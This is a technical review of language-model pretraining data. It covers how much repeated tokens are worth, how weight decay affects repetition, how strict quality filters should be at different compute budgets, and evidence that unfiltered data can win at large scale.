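Chai and Xiong measured the value of a repeated token without relying on a fitted law. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on fresh data for various lengths of time, then looked up how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss as each repeated run. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. Over eight epochs, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 in runs with 300 training tokens per parameter but nothing, or less than nothing, in runs with 5. The effective-data formula gives 0.80 in both cases. They found that repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after roughly

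2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

epochs, which is between 5 and 6 at 20 tokens per parameter and between 10 and 11 at 300.

### Regularisation allows more passes

Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a form of regularisation, meaning a method that limits overfitting. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual documents. The best amount of weight decay is higher for ten epochs than for one.

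Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline with one epoch of the RefinedWeb-filtered pool it came from, which was ten times as large. In their largest experiment, models with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens in total. This table gives the average scores on DataComp-LM's 22 benchmark tasks for the models trained on DCLM-Baseline:

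| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Twice the usual | Three times the usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten epochs. With the best setting, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat one pass over the larger pool across compute budgets that differed by orders of magnitude. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay with the square root of the number of epochs. The table supports this only loosely, since the rule would roughly triple weight decay for ten epochs, but doubling it worked better.

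Their largest experiment had about two unique tokens per parameter. A frontier developer would have about the same ratio in a compute-optimal run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would train a model of roughly 2 trillion parameters on about eleven passes over DCLM-Baseline. If the harm from repetition depends mainly on such ratios, as the penalty formula assumes, the result is encouraging for strict filters. But the experiment used about 1/26,000 of that compute and never had to repeat the larger, looser pool. Fang and colleagues expect that if data became much scarcer relative to compute, a couple of passes over the looser pool would beat heavy repetition of the strict one.

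Other results support stronger regularisation. Lovelace and colleagues report that *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim, Kotha and colleagues, found that the best weight decay for scarce data can be more than ten times the standard value. Chai and Xiong cite the same paper as showing that larger models can keep improving on a fixed dataset with strong weight decay and ensembling (averaging the predictions of several models). In their own experiments, Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting coefficient P by about 70%. The stronger setting gave a higher loss in single-epoch runs and helped only once repetition was heavy. With 250 million unique tokens, the two settings performed about equally at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, but at 10^19 FLOP the stronger setting gave a perplexity of 20.3 and the standard one 23.1.

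The fitted laws give a rough idea of how many extra passes this allows. For a model with 500 million parameters and 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's curve, fitted without weight decay, predicts the lowest loss at about 4.5 epochs. The four-constant law of Lovelace and colleagues predicts it at about 6 epochs with standard weight decay and 12 with strong weight decay. The two teams used different data and optimisers, so only the difference between the 6 and 12 epoch figures isolates the effect of weight decay.

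Better text doesn't seem to stay useful through more repetitions than weaker text. Fang and colleagues saw similar diminishing returns from repetition on C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and Lovelace and colleagues found that overfitting began after about as many epochs on a strictly filtered version of their data as on the original. A strict filter therefore helps only if the benefit of training on better tokens outweighs the loss from repeating them more often.

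### When a looser threshold wins

In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) directly compared repeating the best data with loosening the quality threshold. They divided web text into bands by DCLM classifier score and mixed each band with unlimited ordinary text from the same source. The best 1% of documents held 26 million tokens, and the widest band, from the 80th to the 99th percentile, held 982 million. They trained models of about 100 million parameters on up to 30 billion tokens, with the selected band making up between 10% and 100% of the mixture.

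The best 1% of the data never gave the lowest loss for long. At first the 95th to 99th percentile had the lowest loss, but the wider band from the 90th to the 99th percentile overtook it after about 5 billion training tokens. At 30 billion tokens, the wider band had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the best 1%. Goyal and colleagues had earlier reached a similar conclusion about filters for image–caption training.

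The experiment puts the narrow band at some disadvantage. Even at the lowest share tested, 10%, a run of 30 billion tokens repeats the band's 26 million tokens about 115 times. A share of 2% would have meant 23 passes and might have done much better. The test text was also used to train the classifier. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filters can raise the loss on such text even without any repetition, so some of the gap may come from the band's narrowness.

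The results for larger pools suggest that repetition is still the main cause. When Sedova and colleagues made every band five times as large, the 95th to 99th percentile band stayed ahead for about 14 billion tokens instead of 5 billion. With bands ten times as large, only the best 1% still overfitted. The number of passes over a band is its share of the mixture times the length of the run, divided by the band's size, so with a larger pool, repetition takes longer to cancel the advantage of better text. For a run of fixed length, the trade-off disappears once the best band is large enough.

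A developer does not have to give every accepted document the same number of passes. *InfoLaw* divides a deduplicated web crawl into six quality bands and treats training as the accumulation of information from each. The total is

info = Σ f_d M_d log K × (1 − e^(−λR_d / log K))

where, for band d, M_d is the number of unique tokens used, f_d is the information per token and R_d is the number of passes (not repeats). K is the length of the run in tokens, and λ depends on the model's size. Each band levels off separately, and loss falls as a power of the total. The researchers fitted the law to 27 runs with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It then predicted the loss of runs with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens with an average error of 0.15%.

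They used the law to search for the best mixture for a 2.5-billion-parameter model:

| Quality band | Share of the source text | Share of training tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| Next 15% | 15% | 49% | 3.3 |
| Next 20% | 20% | 1% | 0.05 |
| Bottom 60% | 60% | 0% | 0 |

The pass counts are for a run as long as the source text, the default in these experiments. This mixture gave a lower loss than the fixed recipes in the comparison, one of which would make about 16 passes over the top 5%. But like the effective-data formula, *InfoLaw* cannot represent loss rising with further repetition, so its recommendations are less reliable for recipes that repeat a small band many times.

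Fang and colleagues found a similar result with individual documents. They ranked each document in DCLM-Baseline by its classifier score and by its number of copies in the dataset, and used the worse of the two ranks. When they selected 138 billion tokens from the full 3.8 trillion, taking one copy of each of the best documents worked best. It scored 46.1 on the same 22 tasks, compared with 44.4 for a random sample. When they had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, the best method included more copies of better documents than of weaker ones.

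The extra text can also be code. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of an 84-billion-token web dataset with Python code and found no loss of performance on 19 natural-language tasks.

### How often to repeat a specialist source

The same problem arises when a developer wants a model to be good at German or mathematics but has little text in that domain. Because the rest of the mixture is fresh, the scarce text can be repeated more times. Sedova and colleagues found that the best number of passes rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20 for German text mixed with English. They contrast this with the four passes often recommended for a single dataset, but that figure is roughly how many passes repeated text stays as good as fresh text. Their 15 to 20 is the number that gives the lowest loss when no more fresh German text is available.

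To predict the best share, they applied the effective-data formula only to the scarce text and counted the ordinary tokens at full value. The prediction is still rough, since using it wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share found by trial, but predicting with a law that doesn't account for repetition wasted 88%.

Sedova and colleagues also tested two scarce sources at once, Wikipedia and scientific papers, in runs of 30 billion tokens. The best number of passes was about 30 when the sources had 120 million unique tokens between them (0.4% of the run), and it stayed below 7 when they had 3 billion (10%). Making each source's share proportional to its size worked better when both were very scarce, and equal shares worked better when they were more plentiful. A third method used the law from the German experiments to set the passes for each source separately,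 at 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for the papers, and it beat the best proportional mixture. Developers may therefore be able to tune each scarce source by itself instead of trying every combination.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, studied what determines the best number of passes over specialist text. They mixed web text with code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text, repeated the specialist text one to seven times, and trained every model on the same number of tokens per parameter. Mathematics did best with around 5 passes and the other three with fewer. The best number of passes had a correlation of −0.94 with the lowest loss reached on the domain, so domains that the model could predict better benefited from more repetition. Its correlation was 0.40 with model size and only 0.02 with the amount of unique text.

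Their explanation is that repetition teaches a model both the regularities in a text and its noise, and that the harm from learning noise outweighs the benefit sooner in a noisy domain. But with only four domains, a high correlation is weak evidence for a general rule. Chai and Xiong found nearly the opposite when they trained models on single sources. Heavy repetition was more harmful for text with more predictable word frequencies, such as code, than for books. The studies measured predictability differently, and only one mixed in fresh text, so developers should test how many times each domain can be repeated instead of inferring it from the domain's loss.

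Li, Gu and colleagues found that unique text had a weak effect, while Sedova and colleagues found a large one. These findings are easier to reconcile because the first study covered a much narrower range, with specialist text always making up between 2.5% and 10% of the run before repetition. At 10%, the results of both studies favour single-digit numbers of passes.

### Why larger models seem to tolerate both more and less repetition

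Studies also disagree about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong show that the answer depends on what stays fixed as the model grows. They found that the cost of repetition, compared with training on fresh data, depends mainly on

z = R × N/U

the same combination that appears in the penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. With 1 billion unique tokens for every model, z rises in proportion to the number of parameters, and the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the unique data grew in proportion to the model, the best number for web text stayed near 4. Li, Gu and colleagues scaled their data in this second way, which explains why they did not see larger models overfit sooner.

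### A procedure for choosing

1. Divide the length of the run by the number of tokens that the strict filter keeps. If the result is four or less and the run has at least 20 training tokens per parameter, keep the strict filter, because the repeated text will be nearly as good as fresh text.
2. Between about four and ten passes, tune weight decay before loosening the filter. Start with twice the single-epoch setting and try higher values if the model is large for its data. The right value also depends on the learning rate and other settings, so a number from another team's recipe may not carry over.
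3. Run small models that repeat their data as often as the large run will. To do this, keep the number of training tokens per parameter the same and shrink every quality band by the same factor as the run. Compare the strict filter, a looser one, and a graded mixture in which better bands get more passes. Li, Gu and colleagues argue that a number of passes that is safe in such a small run will also be safe in a larger one. That is a reasonable starting point, but Chai and Xiong found that the best number for code fell slightly as models grew, from 3.1 to 2.5 epochs.
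4. Above about ten passes, admit the next-best band unless the small runs favour more repetition. A specialist source that makes up well under 1% of the run is an exception and may be worth 15 to 30 passes.
5. Go through the whole dataset before starting it again. When Chai and Xiong repeated each section of the data several times in a row, loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spacing the same repeats across epochs.
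6. If another pass raises the held-out loss even with stronger weight decay and no better text is available, try a larger model with fewer passes.

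## How strict the filter should be for a given compute budget

A filtering threshold that suits a short training run can be too strict for a long one, because the longer run repeats the small filtered dataset more times. Goyal, Maini and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) by training CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, on a pool of 128 million image–caption pairs. One of their filters, borrowed from the open dataset LAION, keeps a pair only if an existing CLIP model rates the image and caption as similar enough. About 10% of the pool passes this filter.

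After 128 million samples, the filtered run had made ten passes over its data and the unfiltered run had made one. The filtered run's average accuracy on 18 image classification and retrieval tasks was 7.5 percentage points higher. Its lead shrank as training continued, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered pool produced the better model. By then the filtered run had used each pair about 35 times, compared with three or four times for the unfiltered run.

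Other filters showed the same pattern. When Goyal and colleagues ranked the pairs by CLIP similarity, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best at 32 million samples and keeping the top 40% worked worst. At 640 million samples, the order reversed.

### A scaling law for data that wear out

To predict these reversals, Goyal and colleagues start from a power law for a model of fixed size:

error = a n^b + d

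Here n is the number of samples used so far, counting repeats, d is the error that would remain after unlimited training, and a sets the scale. The exponent b is negative. The further it is from zero, the faster the error falls, so it measures how useful a pool is. With the data divided into tenths by quality score, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth. Doubling the number of fresh samples would remove about 12% of the error above d with the best tenth and 7% with the fourth.

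Repetition weakens the exponent. On pass k + 1 it becomes

b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the half-life, the number of passes it takes for the exponent to halve. The error after k passes is then

a × n₁^(b₁) × (n₂/n₁)^(b₂) × … × (n_k/n_(k−1))^(b_k) + d

where n_j is the number of samples used by the end of pass j, and b_j is the exponent during that pass. By its fourth repetition, the best tenth was less useful than the third tenth on its first pass. The weaker tenths also had shorter half-lives, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to less varied content.

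The law can estimate the result of training on several pools without any runs on the combination. Suppose a model trains on one sample from each of two pools. The first sample multiplies the reducible error by (1 + 1/n)^(b₁), and the second by very nearly (1 + 1/n)^(b₂). Two samples from a single pool with exponent (b₁ + b₂)/2 would have the same effect, so pools of equal size combine by averaging their exponents.

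Combining pools also lengthens the half-life. CLIP training compares each image with the captions of other images in the same batch. A pool of N pairs offers about N² comparisons, but one pass covers only N times the batch size, so doubling the pool doubles the passes needed to cover them all. Goyal and colleagues therefore multiply the half-life by the number of pools combined.

Take two invented pools of 10 million pairs each, with exponents of −0.18 and −0.14 and a half-life of 4 passes. Count n in millions, and set a = 1 and d = 0. Together the pools have an exponent of −0.16 and a half-life of 8 passes. After 20 million samples, a model trained on the better pool alone has made two passes, and its error is

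10^(−0.18) × 2^(−0.151) = 0.595

A model trained on both pools has made one pass, and its error is 20^(−0.16) = 0.619. Continuing in this way gives:

| Samples used | Passes, better pool alone | Error | Passes, both pools | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 2 | 0.595 | 1 | 0.619 |
| 40 million | 4 | 0.548 | 2 | 0.559 |
| 60 million | 6 | 0.530 | 3 | 0.530 |
| 80 million | 8 | 0.521 | 4 | 0.511 |
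| 100 million | 10 | 0.516 | 5 | 0.498 |

Using only the better pool, which is the stricter choice, gives better results up to 60 million samples and worse results afterwards. If the half-life had stayed at 4 passes, the two pools together would not have overtaken the better one until just before 100 million samples. A language model does not compare documents with one another in this way, so the longer half-life probably does not apply to text.

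The effective-data formula for language models discounts repeated tokens and keeps the exponent constant. Goyal and colleagues rejected this approach for mixtures of pools because the average exponent changes during training when the pools lose value with repetition at different rates. Assuming that every pool loses value at the same rate removed this contradiction but fitted the results much worse.

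They fitted their own law to models trained for 2 to 10 passes on single tenths of the data, then used it to predict ImageNet accuracy for looser thresholds. Predicted accuracy was highest with the top 10% of the data for training runs of up to about 100 million samples, with the top 20% from there to 350 million, and with the top 30% beyond that. The first switch comes after about 8 passes over the best tenth, and the second after about 14 passes over the best fifth. The models they trained on the combined data matched these trends.

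These pass counts may not hold for other pools. Under the law, the half-life grows with the size of the pool, so the LAION filter might stay ahead for far more than 40 passes if there were ten times as much data. Goyal and colleagues also leave open whether the exponents would stay the same in a pool 100 times as large. The law also cannot describe a run in which further passes raise the error, because repetition can weaken b but never make it positive.

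### The best share for language models when data are plentiful

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* tested whether the best filtering threshold still depends on compute when no data is repeated. The researchers ranked the documents in Nemotron-CC with BETR, their benchmark-targeted method, and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of its tokens. Even the top 3% holds about 190 billion tokens, more than the 152 billion used in the longest run of their scaling experiments, so no run repeated data.

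Below about 10^21 FLOP, the 3% share gave the best average accuracy on the ten benchmarks that BETR targeted. The 10% share did best around 10^22, and the fitted curves put the 30% share ahead beyond 10^23. The researchers summarised the trend as

F = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

where F is the best retained share in percent and C is the compute in FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP, this gives 4%, compared with 3% for the best of the four shares. At 10^23, it gives 22%, compared with 30%. A smooth curve can't reproduce a choice among four values exactly, and 22% is proportionally closer to 30% than to 10%, so the formula is a fair summary of the fitted curves.

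However, the largest run behind these curves used 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The 30% figure at 10^23 FLOP is a prediction for about 17 times that compute. The formula's switch from 10% to 30%, at about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP, is also outside the tested range. The trained models therefore mainly support the earlier switch, from 3% to 10%.

Under the formula, the share of the pool to keep reaches 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 6,500 times the compute of the largest run. Beyond that, the share exceeds 100%, which is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point. Nemotron-CC had already been cleaned, so keeping all of it doesn't mean training on the raw crawl.

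The same experiment on the other pool, the crawl after filtering with the RefinedWeb rules, gave a much slower change:

F = 6 × 10^(−3) × C^0.14

This formula gives 10% at 10^23 FLOP and does not reach 100% until about 10^30, thousands of times the compute of the largest pre-training runs. The compute budget at which filtering should stop therefore differs by a factor of more than 10,000 between two pools from the same web archive, ranked by the same method. There is reasonable evidence for loosening the filter somewhat as compute grows, but these fits can't show when a developer should stop filtering altogether. Mohri and colleagues, who studied that question directly, project that training language models on unfiltered data can be the best choice with enough compute.

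### Why a larger model changes the threshold more than a longer run

All the figures so far are for compute-optimal runs, where a larger budget pays for both more parameters and more tokens. The BETR researchers also fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and increased only the number of tokens, D. The best share of Nemotron-CC then grew as

F = 0.26 × D^0.13

At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to D, so the exponent for compute is also 0.13, about half of the 0.25 for compute-optimal runs. This table evaluates the three formulas:

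| Compute (FLOP) | Nemotron-CC, compute-optimal | Nemotron-CC, fixed at 6.6 billion parameters | RefinedWeb pool, compute-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10^21 | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| 10^23 | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| 10^24 | 40% | 14% | 14% |

The two Nemotron-CC formulas give a rough estimate of how much each ingredient matters. Parameters and tokens each grow as about C^0.5 in a compute-optimal run. If the best share is a power of each, the formulas together imply

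F ∝ N^0.37 × D^0.13

so ten times as many parameters would raise the best share by a factor of 2.3, and ten times as many tokens by a factor of 1.3. This is only a rough reading of two uncertain fits, but it suggests that most of the loosening comes from the larger model.

The researchers' explanation is that small models need more selective data, while large ones can learn from noisier and more varied text. A small model can store only the most common patterns, so a training step on an unusual page teaches it little that it can retain. Training the model for longer doesn't increase its capacity. The extra tokens only reduce how much it can still learn from the highest-ranked documents, and they do so slowly as long as each document is new.

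For the 7-billion-parameter models, filtering's advantage in benchmark scores also shrank with longer training. On the RefinedWeb pool, BETR's lead over no filtering fell from 6.3 points after 140 billion tokens to 3.2 points after 1.4 trillion, with no data repeated. This doesn't prove that filtering's compute multiplier fell, because accuracy rises more slowly late in training, and even a constant multiplier would produce a smaller gap in points.

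### An experiment that found no clear trend

Nait Saada and colleagues also varied the share of data they kept, the model size and the number of training tokens, again without repeating data. They used ordinary quality classifiers with several sets of high-quality examples. In an appendix, they report no clear trend after allowing for noise, and suggest that BETR's results differ because those results rest on extrapolation.

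Optimal thresholds vary with compute, according to the heading of the same appendix and the caption of its main figure. This is compatible with the text if the best share changed between budgets but in no consistent direction, as it would from noise alone.

The criticism applies well to the claim about 30% at 10^23 FLOP, but less well to the switch from 3% to 10%, which falls within the range of BETR's trained models. The appendix also covers too narrow a range of compute to rule out a gradual trend. The largest training setting in the paper, 1.3 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, takes about 9 × 10^20 FLOP. From the smallest setting to this one, the BETR formula for Nemotron-CC predicts a rise of only 2% to 7%.

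Noise could easily hide a change of that size. Nait Saada and colleagues compared thresholds on separate benchmarks, which vary more between training runs than an average does. When the BETR researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model ten times, the standard deviation was 1.10 points on MMLU and 0.49 on ARC-Easy, but only 0.24 for the average of ten benchmarks. The best threshold may also really behave differently in the two studies because their filters differ. BETR ranks documents by closeness to the benchmarks used for evaluation, whereas most of Nait Saada and colleagues' good sets were general collections such as OpenOrca.

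### Repetition and model capacity

The three experiments differ in whether they could detect an effect of repetition, of model size, or of neither at the scales that matter most:

| Experiment | Repeated data | Model sizes in the threshold comparison | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Up to 50 passes | One | 640 million image–caption samples |
| *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* | No | 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters | 6 × 10^21 FLOP |
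| Nait Saada and colleagues | No | 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters | About 10^21 FLOP |

Goyal and colleagues compared thresholds at a single model size, so model size cannot explain why looser filters did better in their longer runs. Repetition is the obvious cause, although a looser filter also admits more varied images. Mohri and colleagues point out that this design cannot show how filtering interacts with the number of parameters. The BETR experiment can show an effect of model size because it never repeats data, but it doesn't test what happens when a strict filter leaves too little data for a long run.

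For language models, Li, Gu and colleagues isolated repetition more directly by holding the share of specialist text in the training mixture constant and replacing some of the unique specialist tokens with repeats. On Wikipedia, using each token twice raised the loss only slightly, but heavier repetition raised it substantially. More unique text always lowered the loss in the domain, though how much depended strongly on the domain. Loss on text outside the domain hardly changed, so a developer who measures only general web loss could miss the harm.

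When repetition is the problem, a developer can keep the strict threshold by collecting a larger pool, and stronger weight decay may also help. Neither would help if the model is large enough to benefit from more varied text, and the threshold should then be looser even with unlimited data.

Which cause matters more depends on the type of run. When a model of about 8 billion parameters is heavily overtrained on 15 trillion tokens from Nemotron-CC, its small size favours a strict filter, but the length of the run forces a looser one. The fixed-size formula, extrapolated well beyond its data, suggests keeping about 13% of the pool. That leaves roughly 840 billion tokens, which the run would go through 18 times. Keeping 24% would reduce this to ten passes, and keeping 60% to four.

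A compute-optimal run at 10^24 FLOP would not repeat any data, so model size would be the main reason to loosen the filter. The compute-optimal formula suggests keeping 40% of Nemotron-CC, which is 2.5 trillion tokens. The run needs only 1.4 trillion at about 11 tokens per parameter, the best ratio found for the BETR models.

### How to choose a threshold in practice

A developer can first rule out any share of the data that would need more passes than the model can probably handle, then use small runs to choose among the others. Storing each document's score lets the developer try several thresholds without scoring the documents again. In the BETR paper, a sample of 100,000 scored documents was enough to find the threshold that keeps a given share of tokens.

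The candidate shares of data to keep should be well separated, such as 3%, 10% and 30%, because smaller differences are hard to distinguish from noise. The developer should compare them at three or more compute budgets, with the same number of tokens per parameter and passes over the data as the final run. Training one small model for longer instead would probably understate how much the filter should loosen for a larger model.

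*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compares strict and looser filtering with a realistic amount of repetition. With a budget of 100 billion tokens, it tests about 3.6 passes over a strictly filtered German dataset of 28 billion tokens against training on broader web text. As the title indicates, the paper favours repetition. That is plausible at fewer than four passes, where repeated text keeps most of its value, but a single comparison can't show the budget at which a looser filter would become better.

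BETR's threshold experiment measured accuracy only on the ten benchmarks the method targeted. Because targeting them can damage other abilities, a developer who wants a general model should include other benchmarks in the comparison and may need to loosen the filter sooner than the formula suggests.

If the best share of data to keep rises steadily across the small runs, the developer can reasonably filter one step more loosely for a much larger run, but a power law fitted to three or four thresholds is too weak a basis for a bigger change. Two shares perform about equally well near the budget where their ranking flips, so a small mistake there does little harm. If the final run is far beyond the tested range, the developer should compare the two most promising shares at the largest scale the budget allows before choosing one.

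The percentage of data kept in another project is a poor guide, even for the same pool. The 138 billion tokens that Fang and colleagues selected from DCLM-Baseline by classifier score and duplicate count are only about 0.6% of the RefinedWeb-filtered pool. BETR's formula for that pool gives about 7% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens. The two methods rank different documents highest, so a developer who changes the scoring method has to choose the threshold again.

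## When using no filter works best

If the best filter loosens as compute grows, then with enough compute it might keep everything. Mohri and colleagues tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that methods that use more computing eventually overtake methods built on human knowledge.

### The best loss a dataset can give

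Most comparisons of datasets fix a compute budget and ask which dataset produces the better model. Mohri and colleagues took the budget out of the question. They judged a dataset X by the lowest held-out loss that any run on it could reach:

L*(X) = min L(X, N, T), over all N and T

N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens, including repeats. Late overfitting doesn't count against a dataset, because the minimum then falls at an earlier stopping point. But a small, excellent dataset does badly if even the best run exhausts it.

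A filter only removes text, and an ideal learner could ignore that text anyway, so it would never do worse without the filter. But real models use the same parameters for good and bad text, and we need experiments to find out whether these models can ignore the bad text.

Mohri and colleagues drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the raw crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, made with the English, repetition and stop-word filters, the full RefinedWeb rules and the DCLM-Baseline pipeline. They made each run twice as long as the last, evaluated it five times and kept the best result. They also tuned weight decay, which helped limit overfitting on the small filtered datasets.

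### Where the unfiltered text moves ahead

Small models did best on filtered data, but from 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample eventually gave the lowest loss. Results on three easy benchmarks (PIQA, ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, a test of social common sense) showed roughly the same trends but were much noisier.

The DCLM-Baseline pipeline left only 14 million tokens, so it might have done worse only because its dataset was so small. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens, more than the 87 million that the RefinedWeb rules left. Large models with enough training still did better on the unfiltered sample and on the loosely filtered ones.

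With larger samples, they compared the unfiltered text only with the RefinedWeb version. They looked for the crossing point, the shortest run on unfiltered text that beats the best run of any length on filtered text. These are the approximate crossings for the 1-billion-parameter model, with the last three columns calculated from the number of epochs and the 13% of tokens that the RefinedWeb rules keep:

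| Unfiltered sample | Epochs to the crossing | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Filtered tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10^18 | 0.09 |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10^19 | 0.26 |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10^20 | 1.3 |

With a sample 15 times as large, the unfiltered text needed about 150 times as much training to overtake the filtered text. The number of unique tokens per parameter (last column) may explain why. At 0.09, a model of this size has little more to learn from the filtered text after a few passes, so almost any extra text helps. At 1.3, the model can keep learning from the filtered text for longer, so the unfiltered text has to produce a better model to overtake it.

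Larger models need fewer epochs before unfiltered text overtakes filtered text. For the 80-million-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version on the 670-million-token sample but never on the 10-billion-token one.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues also added random strings to some copies of the 670-million-token sample and documents with shuffled words to others. Large enough models tolerated the random strings, and the shuffled documents helped. A 330-million-parameter model trained on the sample plus twice as much shuffled text had a lower average loss on held-out crawl text than one trained on the sample alone.

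A model can still learn from shuffled text. For example, a shuffled page about gardening still shows that "compost" and "soil" occur together. Junk might also act as a regulariser by making it harder for the model to memorise the real documents. Mohri and colleagues leave this possibility open, and it matters because there are easier ways to regularise a model than training it on junk.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens of RefinedWeb-filtered text. With ordinary training, loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose steadily. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum to 3.841 and delayed it to epoch 28. Combining lighter noise with reading some text backwards and sometimes predicting tokens further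 ahead lowered the minimum to 3.805.

So noise can help a model get more out of a filtered dataset. This noise is only loosely comparable to junk in a crawl, because Chen and colleagues always trained the model to predict the original token, whereas a model trained on random strings has to predict the strings. They also used much weaker weight decay than Mohri and colleagues, which left more overfitting for the noise to reduce.

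Other work suggests that random junk can do harm. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) cites evidence that noise can cut the amount of knowledge a model stores by a factor of up to 20. That would hurt small models most, which fits the crossings. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) examines another risk, that noise makes training diverge, meaning that the loss shoots up instead of falling. The researchers inserted random tokens into clean text. They usually drew the tokens from a small set because real junk such as hash codes uses only digits and a few letters. If a run diverges, the developer may never reach the best loss the dataset could give.

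### Why a large model can keep bad text separate

Mohri and colleagues offer a mathematical model in which size alone determines whether junk data does harm. It predicts an output vector by multiplying an input vector by a matrix of rank r. The rank is the number of independent patterns the matrix can hold, so it represents model size.

The data come from several tasks, each with one pattern to learn. The inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to. The lowest error that a matrix of rank r can reach is then

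σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + σ²_ρ + noise

where ρ is the number of patterns in the data and the σ² are their strengths, from strongest to weakest. A matrix of rank r learns the r strongest patterns and misses the rest.

A hypothetical mixture contains 70% advertising, 20% explanations and 10% proofs, and each pattern's strength equals its share of the data. A matrix of rank 1 learns only the advertising. At rank 2 it also learns the explanations, and at rank 3 it learns all three patterns, so the advertising no longer does any harm. If a filter removes the advertising, rank 2 is enough to learn both useful patterns. Filtering therefore saves one unit of capacity, which helps a small model but not one large enough to learn all three patterns anyway.

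Completely random strings contain no pattern, so they take up no capacity in this model. That is too optimistic for a real network, which must learn from limited data that the strings have no pattern. Because the result assumes unlimited data, it can't explain overfitting or predict how long a run takes to reach the crossing.

The assumption that a task can be identified from its input can also fail. When a language model predicts the first word of a document, it has no earlier text to indicate whether the document is shuffled. When Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on first tokens only, the model trained with shuffled text no longer had an advantage. They don't consider this a serious problem, because few people use a language model only to guess first words.

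### Text that misleads

Bad text is more harmful when it looks exactly like good text. Casino advertising is irrelevant to geography, so a large model can learn from it without changing its answers to geography questions. An encyclopaedia-style page giving Copenhagen as the capital of France is misleading because it contradicts the correct answer, and extra parameters don't help the model identify which answer is correct.

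In an appendix, Mohri and colleagues work out when a filter helps with this. They suppose that a large, well-trained model answers a question by a weighted vote among the training examples most similar to it. Let p be the share of the vote for the right answer before filtering. Let ρ (no longer the number of patterns) be the rate at which the filter keeps relevant wrong examples, divided by the rate at which it keeps relevant right ones. Filtering then reduces the loss on the right answer by

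−log(p + (1 − p)ρ)

| Share of relevant text that is right | ρ = 0 (removes every error) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.41 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.64 |

If most of the relevant text is already correct, even a perfect filter helps little. A filter helps only if it distinguishes true text from false, and the usual quality filters aren't designed to do that. They select for text that reads well, so they may keep a polished falsehood and remove a clumsy but correct forum post, which would push ρ above 1.

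To estimate how much of the crawl is misleading, Mohri and colleagues searched it for keywords from exam questions in four MMLU subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge the matching documents. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents supported the right answer and 0.23 contradicted it, so about 92% of the documents that did either were right. In world religions, no document contradicted the right answer. Most matches were either unrelated to the question or on its topic without supporting or contradicting the answer.

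This is a small check, and exam subjects may make the web look more accurate than it is. p could be much lower for questions on which people deliberately spread false claims, such as vaccine safety.

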